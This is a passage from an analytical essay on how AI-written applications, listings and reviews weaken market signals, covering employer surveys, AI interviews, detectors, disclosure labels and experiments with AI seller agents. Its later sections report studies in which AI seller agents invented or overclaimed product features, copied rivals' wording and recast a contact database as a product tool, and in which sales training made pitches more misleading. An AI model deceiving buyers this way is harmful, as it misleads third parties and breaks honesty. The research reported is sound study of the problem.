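Buyers can look for other evidence once they realize that AI can write a convincing letter, listing or review, but in late 2024 many readers apparently hadn't.

### Do readers suspect AI?

Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny application, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all four, but the researchers told one group that Alex had written the email, a second that AI had, and a third that it could be either. They didn't mention AI to a fourth group. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, skill and diligence.

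| What participants heard | Average rating of Alex (0 = average) |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the email | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI rated Alex as highly as people who believed Alex had written every word. Those who had to guess whether AI was used rated Alex slightly lower. Their average ratings were consistent with assuming a 19% chance that AI wrote the email and a 14% chance that it wrote the cover letter.

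Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the share of their messages that AI wrote may have been much lower, since on average they had used it this way on 2.25 days out of 14, sometimes only for editing. A guess of 19% may have been about right for an ordinary email in 2024, though 14% was probably too low for a cover letter. The participants who heard nothing are better evidence of misplaced trust, because they seem not to have considered AI at all. Participants also risked nothing by trusting Alex, and an employer with a salary to pay might have been warier.

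By late 2026 many employers seemed to worry that they were too suspicious of applicants. Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reports a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. In the UK and Ireland, 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Employers seldom find out whether someone they rejected was genuine, so the figure is a better measure of their doubts than of how often they wrongly rejected someone.

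### Which response repairs which loss

Distrust stops buyers from overpaying on average, but it doesn't help them tell good sellers from bad ones. To do that, they need evidence that AI writing can't easily replace. The kind of evidence depends on whether the text omits facts, masks differences in ability or contains made-up claims.

| Response | Omitted defects | Masked ability | Invented claims | Who bears most of the cost |
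|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and work history | Partly, if past buyers complained | Yes, for people with a history | Partly | Newcomers |
| Supervised work trial | No | Yes | Only claims about skill | Applicants and employers |
| Inspection | Yes, if the defect shows | No | Yes, about the item | Whoever pays the inspector |
| Returns guarantee | Yes, after the sale | No | Yes, after the sale | Sellers |
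| Limit or charge on applications | No | Only indirectly | No | People who need many attempts |
| AI detector | No | No | No | People it flags wrongly |
| AI-use label | No | No | No | People who admit using AI |

An employer can use a work trial to check whether a bookkeeper can reconcile a set of accounts. Testing a camera's owner won't reveal that the shutter sticks, but a returns guarantee lets the buyer send the camera back. A guarantee is less useful to the employer because it can't restore the month lost to an incompetent bookkeeper.

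### Ratings and work history

After Freelancer.com launched its AI Bid Writer, the link between callbacks and a freelancer's ranking on the platform, which depends on past reviews, grew 5% stronger. Cui and colleagues interpret this as employers turning to evidence that is harder to fake.

A 5% rise sounds trivial beside the 51% fall in the link between callbacks and tailoring, but ranking mattered far more to begin with. Converted into standard deviations, the study's estimates are:

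| Gain in the chance of a callback from one standard deviation of | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | 0.65 points | 0.32 points |
| Ranking | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |

By this measure, ranking gained about as much as tailoring lost.

Employers may not have chosen to rely more on reviews, however. They see the highest-ranked freelancers first, so reading less of the list would also give those freelancers a larger share of callbacks. The link between ranking and job offers didn't change. On Upwork, Siddiq and Zhang found that reputation became slightly less important in the work most exposed to AI. The evidence that employers shifted to reputation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they gave tailoring less weight.

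If employers do rely more on reputation, newcomers will find it harder to get hired. Suppose a client can hire an established freelancer whose ratings imply a 70% chance of good work, and half of newcomers would do good work. Before AI, 60% of the good newcomers and 20% of the others sent tailored proposals, so a newcomer who sent one had a 75% chance of doing good work, and the client would hire them over the established freelancer. If AI lets every newcomer send a tailored proposal, that chance falls to 50% and the client picks the established freelancer. Good newcomers then can't get the first job that would earn them a rating unless they work for much less. Cui and colleagues note that other evidence may be even scarcer for first-time jobseekers and college applicants.

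### Interviews and work trials

Work trials don't depend on a track record, so they suit newcomers better, but they take time. On Freelancer.com the average coding job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release. An hour's supervised trial for each applicant would take more than a working week, to fill a job worth perhaps $150. Employers can realistically run trials only for a shortlist, which they still have to draw up from evidence that is quicker to gather.

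AI interviewers could make the shortlist longer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' guide and asked its own follow-up questions. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

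Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants assigned to the AI were 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people, since those who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

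The transcripts suggest this may be because AI interviews covered more topics on average, and 42% of them met the researchers' standard for a complete interview, compared with 39% of human ones. But recruiters judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, and they may have judged the AI's more generously. After AI interviews, they also relied less on interview scores and more on the language test. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post as the firm's chief AI economist.

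This experiment compares two kinds of interviewer, so it can't show that interviews are more informative than written applications. *Better Together* (2025) comes closer. In its two experiments, candidates shortlisted from AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than those shortlisted from résumés. The final interview is a more demanding test than a letter, though passing it isn't the same as doing the job well.

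AI interviews also have drawbacks. In the Philippine experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the technology failed in 7% of cases. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

Good applicants may also stay away. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, but they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that offering the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones. People who already have a job can be more selective, and Cawley (2026), in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*, describes them avoiding firms that use these interviews.

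Applicants can also use AI during remote interviews. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised use of AI. That figure combines suspected and confirmed cases, and covers more than interviews. A Manchester recruiter told the site that delays, filler phrases and unnatural language reveal AI use, but a nervous applicant may show all three, so meeting in person is a more reliable remedy.

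Many employers have responded by adding an extra human interview, which slows hiring. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in Greenhouse's five-country survey had done so, though Greenhouse has an interest in showing that hiring has become difficult.

### How more testing can reveal less

A work trial can also change which customers an AI company wants. Vaccari proves that, because of this, requiring employers to offer more testing can leave them knowing less about applicants.

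Suppose there is one AI company in the earlier cover-letter example, where being thought able is worth 10. Of the 100 applicants, 95 are able. Computing costs the company 0.8 per unit of letter quality, which is as much as the AI saves an able applicant. For a fixed cost of 40, the company can improve the tool so that able applicants need 0.1 of effort per unit instead of 0.2.

1. With no trial, only letters can prove ability. If the company improves its tool, each able applicant buys enough help for a letter of quality 8.3, and the company earns 79 in total, or 39 after paying for the improvement. Helping the five less able applicants to send the same letter as everyone else would earn it only 21. The company therefore serves the able, and their letters prove their ability.
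2. Now a trial becomes available that can cost a less able applicant up to 9 and costs an able one much less. It does most of the work of deterring imitators, so able applicants need only a tenth as much help with their letters. The company would earn 8 from them, and spending 40 on a better tool no longer makes sense.
3. The company serves the five less able applicants instead and earns about 1. Each of them spends 9 on the trial and 0.5 on a letter, and employers value everyone at the average, 9.5. An able applicant could gain only another 0.5 by standing out, and the company sets its prices so that a letter good enough to do this would cost more than that.

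Everyone now completes the same trial and sends the same letter, so employers learn nothing from either. If the trial had cost less able applicants 10 each, none of them would have imitated the able ones, and the trial would have revealed ability completely.

An employer who foresaw this wouldn't pay for the trial, so the result matters mainly when someone else, such as a regulator, imposes the trial. The result also depends on a single company selling the AI tool, because applicants' signals reveal their ability when several companies sell the same one. Since several companies now sell similar chatbots, the result is better read as a warning about half-measures than as a forecast.

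### Inspections and guarantees

For goods, the buyer needs evidence about the item. In the earlier bicycle example, silence about the gears cost the seller $15 in an owner's listing and $40 in a photo-generated one. Suppose a bicycle shop will certify sound gears for $20. An owner who wrote the listing wouldn't buy the certificate, because it would recover only $15, but one who used the photo tool would, because it would recover $40. The certificate gives the buyer more certainty than the owner's words did, but the owner of a sound bicycle now loses $20 instead of $15.

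A guarantee can be cheaper. If the seller promises to pay the $90 for new gears should the old ones prove worn, the promise costs almost nothing when the bicycle is sound and $90 when it is bad. The owner of a bad bicycle therefore can't copy the promise for free, as they could a good description. But the buyer has to be able to collect, which is hard with a private seller unless the marketplace holds the money. The seller also has to trust the buyer not to wear out the gears and then complain. Refunds also do little to deter dishonest sellers whose margins are large, as in the earlier blouse example.

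Employers can't recover the time they spend on a freelancer whose work disappoints them, but they can limit how much money they lose. Employers on Freelancer.com usually pay in stages, so one who dislikes the first part of the work can stop before paying for the rest.

### Limits and charges on applications

Now that tailoring a letter takes little time, a platform can make applications a sign of interest again by limiting how many each person can send. Someone with six applications a month who uses one on a small coding job probably wants that job.

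Freelancer.com was already limiting bids and charging for more when it launched its AI tool in 2023. Free members could send 6 bids a month, members paying $4.99 could send 50, and members paying $8.95 could send 100. The extra 50 bids on the $8.95 plan cost about 8 cents each, so the price did little to deter paying members. That plan also included the AI Bid Writer, so members with 100 bids to send could write each one with a click.

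A higher charge could discourage unsuitable applicants even if everyone pays the same. Suppose a job would bring a freelancer $60 in profit, and a suitable applicant has a 5% chance of getting it while an unsuitable one has 0.5%. With a charge of $1 per application, the suitable applicant can expect to gain $2 on average and the unsuitable one to lose 70 cents. But this works only if employers can later tell the two apart. If they can't, and both applicants have a 2% chance, both can expect to gain 20 cents and both apply. So a charge complements an interview or a trial but can't replace it. It is also hardest on newcomers, who need more attempts to get a first job, and on people for whom a dollar is a lot of money.

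### Detectors and false accusations

Some readers prefer to screen out AI text directly. As with reviews and cover letters, most people can't identify it by eye, and Dibia cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use AI for writing every day do much better. Cui and colleagues describe detection software as unreliable, although commercial detectors did well on the small set of medical personal statements that Cumbo and colleagues tested.

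Even a good detector may not help an employer. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants used AI, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 48 people who used AI and about one who didn't. False accusations are a much smaller share of the flags than in the earlier hotel review example because AI use is much more common. But if the applicants who used AI are as able as the others, an employer who rejects all 49 loses about half the applicants, and those who remain are no better on average. Some of the 48 may have used AI only to correct their English, which can make an expert's letter more informative. The applicant who was wrongly flagged has no easy way to prove that they didn't use AI.

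### What happens to people who admit using AI

Labels avoid detection errors if senders are honest, but Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent the loss of trust. In one of their tests, students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, according to AZ Big Media's *Researchers discover disclosing AI usage can backfire*. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

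Part of this penalty may be reasonable. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read an apology or an accusation and judged how likely it was to come from a warm or a cold person. They treated messages with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's character, which is reasonable because a machine may have chosen the words. But the same reasoning doesn't justify trusting a listing less when it gives a mileage that the buyer can check.

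Whether disclosure pays depends on the chance of getting caught. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models people who post content online. Viewers value labelled content at a fraction f of its quality v, and multiply this by a further fraction k if the platform catches someone hiding AI use. If d is the chance of detection, then:

value if disclosed = f × v

expected value if hidden = (1 − d) × v + d × k × f × v

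If f and k are both one half, disclosing AI use is better for the user than hiding it only when the platform catches more than two-thirds of those who hide it. Because detection is poor, honest users will often do worse than those who hide their use.

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, surveyed freelancers and clients about AI in freelance work generally. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. In interviews, freelancers' most common policy was to tell clients only if they asked. Many freelancers assumed that clients could already tell, while clients were only moderately confident that they could. Banning AI may reduce disclosure further, because freelancers often took a ban as a reason to keep quiet. Yet 78% of clients said they would allow AI, so some freelancers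 are probably hiding AI use that their clients would accept.

People who don't use AI can lose as well. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that readers may be suspicious of someone who denies using AI when they can't check the claim. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) paired a news article with either a real photo or an AI-generated image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower when people thought the picture was AI-generated, even if it was real. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to think its photos are fake, so the belief may not explain the whole difference.

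Labels can also reduce sellers' sales. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosing AI involvement cut the click-through rate of advertisements by about 31.5%. Other research on advertising is less clear. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects. Fewer clicks don't show whether buyers chose better or worse, because the label gives no information about the product.

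EMARKETER's *Amazon’s AI disclosure rule raises the cost of credible product imagery* reports that in July 2026 Amazon began requiring outside sellers to label product images and videos that contain AI-generated people. The rule follows a New York law on "synthetic performers" in advertising. Sellers must add the label whether or not the product shown exists. The rule doesn't cover AI-written descriptions, even those that leave out a defect such as a coat's broken zip.

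## When AI agents write offers for AI buyers

A seller who posts an AI-written listing for a coat without reading it still knows that the zip is broken and could have mentioned it. When a company lets an AI agent write and rewrite its offers, the agent decides what to claim, which removes that check. The reader may also be an AI agent. For example, an agent that needs the current price of a product on Amazon can read the descriptions of competing "tools" (programs that fetch data for a fee) and choose one.

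### A market for data tools

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two such markets from real tools on the Apify store, where developers sell programs that collect data from websites. Ten of the tools advertised Amazon data and ten advertised Instagram data. For each platform, the researchers wrote 360 questions, each asking for one of twelve fields, such as price or bestseller rank, for one of 30 products or accounts. They ran every tool on every product or account before trading began, so they knew which questions each tool could answer.

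The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions. Four others, including a database of sellers' contact details, could answer none. A buyer choosing a tool at random would succeed 28% of the time on Amazon and 35% on Instagram.

For each question, a buyer agent saw only the ten descriptions, in random order and under code names, and picked a tool. Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a sample of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. The researchers told it to get its tool picked more often in the next round and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions, and the seller agents could rewrite them before each of the next 19 rounds. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same AI model. The researchers tried five models as sellers and two coding agents, Claude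 Code and Codex, as buyers.

Tang and colleagues counted two kinds of bad claim:

- An *unsupported* claim names a field that is missing from the sample output the seller agent saw. This measures honesty.
- An *overclaimed* field is one that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts, whatever the seller saw. This measures accuracy.

If the sample shows a price and a star rating but no bestseller rank, a seller that advertises the rank makes an unsupported claim. If the tool finds star ratings for only ten of the 30 products, a seller that advertises ratings overclaims, even though it had evidence for the claim.

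### Five models under the same instruction

The table gives averages over the last five rounds on Amazon, with Claude Code as the buyer. The vendors' own descriptions had about 0.5 unsupported and 0.4 overclaimed fields each, and Claude Code succeeded 87% of the time with them.

| Sellers' model | Fields claimed | Unsupported | Overclaimed | Buyer picked the first tool listed | Buyer's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
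| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 68% | 26% |

Under all five models, sellers began claiming more fields, including more that their tools seldom returned. But under the first four models in the table, unsupported claims hardly rose on Amazon. These sellers mostly added fields they had seen in their sample, so much of the extra inaccuracy looks like generalising from one example rather than lying. However, they kept the vendors' existing claims even when the sample contradicted them.

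Buyers often did better with these rewritten descriptions than with the vendors' own. Their success rate was higher at the end than at the start in 11 of the 16 markets with these four models. On Instagram, Claude Code's success rate rose from 74% to about 90% when the sellers ran on Claude, GPT or Grok. A likely reason is that the sellers replaced vague promises, such as "complete data", with the names of specific fields.

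Gemini sellers behaved differently, claiming fields that their own sample contradicted and copying the wording of whichever tools buyers chose most. The seller of the contact database at first described it accurately and got no customers. By the fourth round it presented the database as a product lookup tool, and buyers began to choose it, up to 53 times a round. Twice it went back to describing a contact database, and each time its sales stopped until it copied the product tools again. When Claude Code bought from sellers on the other four models, the same tool ended the run with an accurate description and no customers.

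The table shows that the average description from a Gemini seller listed 8.1 fields, but the tool usually returned only 2.3 of them, or 28%. That is about the chance that a tool picked at random can answer a question, so a buyer who read that a tool returned a certain field had almost no reason to expect it. About two-thirds of the Claude sellers' claims were accurate.

Success with Gemini sellers, averaged over both buyer agents, fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. As the descriptions became alike, buyers chose the first tool on the list 61–79% of the time. Because the list was in random order, this was little better than picking a tool at random. Buyers sent between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions to tools that could answer fewer than one in ten questions.

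The best tools can lose business even when buyers don't suffer. Buyers chose the most capable Amazon tool about 63% of the time when vendors wrote the descriptions, but 21% of the time when DeepSeek sellers wrote them. Buyers still succeeded nearly 90% of the time with DeepSeek sellers because they had moved to other tools that worked.

These descriptions are cheap talk, since every vendor wants customers whatever its tool can do, and theory predicts that such claims will carry no information. The claims were uninformative under only one of the five models, although exaggeration could benefit sellers in all the markets. Under the other four, the seller agents' restraint protected buyers. With only five models, the study can't show how common such restraint is. Each model also ran inside its maker's own agent software, which may account for some of the differences. Most of the researchers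 work at Google or Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make Google's model look bad.

### One sentence about accuracy

Tang and colleagues then reran the Amazon market for ten rounds, giving the Gemini sellers different instructions. The table gives averages over the last five rounds, with Claude Code as the buyer.

| Instruction | Unsupported claims | Buyer's success |
|---|---|---|
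| Get selected more often | 3.9 | 41% |
| The same, plus a sentence telling sellers to describe only what the tool returns | 0.8 | 94% |
| Your revenue depends entirely on being selected | 5.4 | 30% |

Adding one sentence to the seller agent's instructions removed most of the false claims, and buyers did better than they did with the vendors' own descriptions. But the vendor writes those instructions, and the vendor of the contact database would lose all its customers if it added the sentence.

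Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had much less success with a similar instruction. They built a simulated shop from real product catalogues and had AI merchants compete to sell similar goods. They told the merchants to include an attribute only if the product had it. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes that merchants added to their listings were still false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure.

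The researchers tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties made much difference, and only for two of the four models. Under this warning, GPT-4.1-mini still invented 48% of its additions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash invented 43%.

### Why the instruction worked in only one study

The merchants also had a competitive instruction that conflicted with the request for honesty. One version said that beating competitors was their only objective and that they should "Match or exceed what the top sellers list." Another told them not to omit anything that rivals advertised and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers," which an agent could easily take to include the request for honesty. A merchant whose jacket isn't waterproof can't truthfully match a rival's listing for one that is.

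Tang and colleagues added their sentence to a milder objective. They didn't test it with their stronger wording about revenue, and it might also have failed with that wording.

The goods also differed. Yang and colleagues focused on crowded markets, where rivals offer nearly the same product and a merchant can stand out only by adding something. In their study, merchants with a distinctive product seldom invented anything. Most of the data tools, by contrast, had something true and distinctive to advertise. Even the contact database could offer email addresses and tax numbers, though the buyers weren't looking for them.

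Yang and colleagues also used older models, which may have followed the honesty instruction less reliably. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. If a merchant repeats ten true attributes and adds a false one, it scores 100% on Yang and colleagues' measure because everything it added was false, while Tang and colleagues would count one unsupported claim.

The conflict between instructions seems the most likely main cause, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. To test it directly, researchers could give the newer models both the honesty sentence and the order to match their rivals.

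The pressure may be realistic, because AI buyers favour padded listings. Yang and colleagues showed them two listings for the same product, one with a single invented feature added, and even the model that chose the padded listing least often chose it 80% of the time. That choice may have been reasonable, since the buyers had no way to check the feature and a product that really had it would have been better.

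### Training a model to sell

A company can also train the model itself to sell. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and another AI model, playing 20 different shoppers, chose between them. The researchers then trained the writing model on the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments.

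The models had instructions to stay true to the product description. The table shows how the trained models performed against the originals, and how often a third AI model judged a pitch misleading.

| Model and training | Gain in share of simulated sales | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.1 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
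| Llama, winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one case, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The 14% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches per thousand to 26. The grading model checked each set of pitches three times and found no difference in two of those checks. A second experiment, with simulated shoppers described by age, income and similar facts, gives somewhat stronger evidence. In it, the same training raised Llama's rate of misleading pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%.

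El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches by the original Llama and the trained one. People preferred the trained model's text in 56% of 925 comparisons. Misleading pitches were too rare to explain this, so the model must mostly have learned other ways to appeal to shoppers. The experiment suggests that training on sales can make a model's pitches more misleading, but the effect was small here, and well over 95% of the pitches still passed the check for misleading claims after training.

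### When buyers can walk away

Tang and colleagues left prices, vendor names and usage figures out of the market in *Toolflation* so that only the descriptions could affect buyers' choices. Every question also began a new session, so a buyer that got nothing from the contact database wouldn't know to avoid it next time. In a real store, a useless tool might lose most of its customers after a few failed calls. The fall to 30% therefore measures how uninformative the descriptions became, and probably overstates what buyers would lose where they can remember sellers or see their ratings.

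The buyers also had to choose a tool, even if they believed none of the descriptions. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) instead let AI buyers stay out of the market. He studied credence goods, services such as car repairs where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran all eight agents, and they met only once.

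Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth 10. A big repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only a small one. A buyer who didn't buy a repair got 1.6. With no rules, a seller could do the small repair every time and charge for the big one. The small repair had a 50% chance of working, so it was worth 5 on average, and a buyer who expected to get it should have refused any price above 3.4.

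A seller could have charged 3 and made a profit of 1. But the AI sellers asked for more, so the buyers stayed away.

| Rule | AI buyers who bought from AI sellers | People who bought from human sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 66% |
| The seller must charge for the repair it actually does | 0% | about 66% |
| The seller must fix the problem | 100% | about 78% |

The third rule, liability, worked because the buyer no longer had to trust the seller. At a price of 8, a buyer sure of a working repair gains 2, which is more than 1.6. Sellers could still charge for a big repair after doing a small one, and usually did.

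The human markets worked fairly well without liability because most sellers were honest and many buyers trusted them. The AI buyers were right to distrust sellers instructed to maximise their own income, since those sellers did intend to cheat. But the buyers couldn't see the sellers' instructions, so they also avoided sellers told to maximise the combined income of both sides, who would have treated them honestly.

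Erlei tested the effect of showing those instructions to human buyers in a market where human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. With no rules, 80% of buyers bought when they could see the objective, compared with 66% when they couldn't. Showing the objective helps only if sellers can't lie about it, or every seller would claim to have chosen a generous one.

### Repeat dealing, deposits and complaints

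Repeat dealing gives buyers only limited protection. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-5.1. When the agents traded for 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers entered the market, but sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about buyers. Letting buyers recognise sellers who had cheated them had only small and inconsistent effects. Buyers paid attention to how low prices were, not to whether those prices gave sellers a reason to cheat.

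Each buyer in that experiment knew only its own history with a seller. Public ratings could spread the information faster, but they didn't keep sellers honest in a simulation by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, 2026). GPT-4o sellers decided what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and GPT-4o buyers rated them afterwards. Sellers exploited the rating system by advertising high quality and delivering low quality. They did so less when they could attach a deposit to a claim. A buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and won the deposit by showing that the claim was false.

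The deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a seller saves $10 by delivering the worse version, and buyers challenge a quarter of false claims. If every challenge to a false claim succeeds, cheating loses money on average only when the deposit is above $40. A deposit is a form of liability, so this result fits Erlei's, but a deposit also requires someone who can establish the truth after the sale.

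Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that see only complaints. In their simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the penalty starts only above a complaint rate of about 7.5%:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and reputation runs from 0 to 1. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation receives a penalty 4.6 times as large as a seller with a reputation of zero. The larger penalty makes up for the fact that buyers check trusted sellers less closely and so complain less often about their false claims. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a strict penalty that counted every complaint.

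The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but by itself it hardly changed what the merchants claimed. The agents didn't connect their falling sales with their false claims. They changed their behaviour when, after each fall in reputation, the researchers added a note to their instructions telling them to undo their last change. A version of the note that stayed in place reduced the false share of their additions by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A company losing sales to the penalty would have a reason to add such a note itself.

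A store for data tools might not need deposits or complaints. Tang and colleagues point out that the platform can observe the tools running, so it could show which fields each one has actually returned beside the vendor's description. A marketplace for used cameras has no comparable record of faults such as a sticking shutter.

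## What an assistant for honest disclosure would have to do

Often only the owner of a camera knows that its shutter sticks. If an AI tool writes the listing, what the buyer learns depends on whether the tool asks about faults and includes the answer. But the tool works for the seller, who may not want buyers to know. Tang and colleagues point out that developers mostly test whether a model is honest with the person it is talking to. A seller's tool can pass that test and still mislead a buyer it never talks to.

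### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, they should not, by default, mislead users, developers or third parties, which include buyers (OpenAI, 2025). The rule covers both false statements and "lying by omission", meaning deliberately withholding information. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule, though they also mention small edits without describing them.

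The rule gives buyers less protection than it seems to. OpenAI counts an omission as a lie if the missing information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The user here is the seller, who already knows the gears are worn. On a literal reading of the rule, a listing that leaves out the wear isn't a lie by omission, although the same sentence forbids misleading third parties.

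An explicit instruction can also override the rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to deflect if customers ask whether it is based on GPT-4, and the model should comply. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it doesn't want the model itself to "police the truth" of what a developer requests.

| What the seller does | How the rules seem to apply |
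|---|---|
| Sends a photo and asks for a listing | The model can't withhold a fault it doesn't know about, but shouldn't claim that the gears work |
| Mentions the worn gears and asks for an attractive listing | Dropping the gears would probably mislead the buyer, and the seller didn't ask for that |
| Asks the model to leave out the gears | The instruction is explicit, so the model may follow it |
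| Asks the model to write that the gears are new | This is explicit too, but higher-ranking rules, such as those against breaking the law, may apply |

Any of the cases in the first three rows could produce a glowing but incomplete listing. The first case is probably the most common, and in it the model can follow the rule perfectly while the buyer still learns nothing about the gears.

OpenAI also permits most persuasion on request, and gives the example of a user who asks the model to change their mind about taxes. Someone looking for a bicycle hasn't asked to be persuaded.

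Anthropic draws the line differently in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its models. In the version published in January 2026, the honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay written on request isn't a lie. Whether Claude should help with something that may deceive other people depends mainly on the potential harm. But Anthropic also expects Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. A sales listing for a bicycle is hard to classify under these rules because the seller requests it as they would an essay, but the buyer reads it as a statement of fact.

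### When a model should ask

The Model Spec contains some parts of a design for helping people disclose, though neither set of rules is such a design. When a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI would like the model to ask about special memories before writing, because a generic card isn't much use.

However, OpenAI encourages such questions only when the model is chatting with a person. If a program will use the output directly, the model should produce the requested output even if the request is ambiguous. This probably applies to a button that drafts a listing and puts it straight into a form. The marketplace would therefore have to build the questions into the button.

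Another of OpenAI's examples shows how easily a model can add typical details. A user wants a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI marks a tweet that repeats only those facts as a violation. The approved answer offers several livelier versions, one of which mentions croissants and cronuts, although the user never said what the bakery sells. The model presents this version as an option and asks what else to include, so a baker who doesn't make cronuts can easily correct it. Someone selling a used bicycle has less reason to correct an added detail such as "smooth-shifting gears".

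### A listing for a bicycle with worn gears

The owner of the five-year-old bicycle from earlier uploads photos and types, "City bike, 21 gears, works well. Write me a nice ad." The photos show the scratches on the frame, but not the slipping chain, the new brakes or the winters the bicycle spent outdoors.

The assistant first asks about something the photos can't show: "Does the chain slip or jump when you pedal hard uphill?" The owner answers, "A bit, on the steep one by the station. I think the gears are worn." If the assistant had asked only whether the bicycle had any defects, the owner might have said "not really", because they had long been used to the slipping. The assistant then asks about recent repairs and where the bicycle has been kept. It also asks whether the wheels run straight, but the owner doesn't know.

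The assistant should probably ask about four questions. Each one takes effort to answer, and in Castro and colleagues' model, people accept the default when explaining takes too much effort. The assistant should choose the questions whose answers could change the price most. For a used bicycle, it should ask about the gears before the bell, because half of the bicycles in the earlier example need new gears, which cost $90, and few buyers care about a missing bell. A marketplace could use past complaints that goods were not as described to choose the questions for each type of item.

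**Keeping the particulars.** The assistant drafts this:

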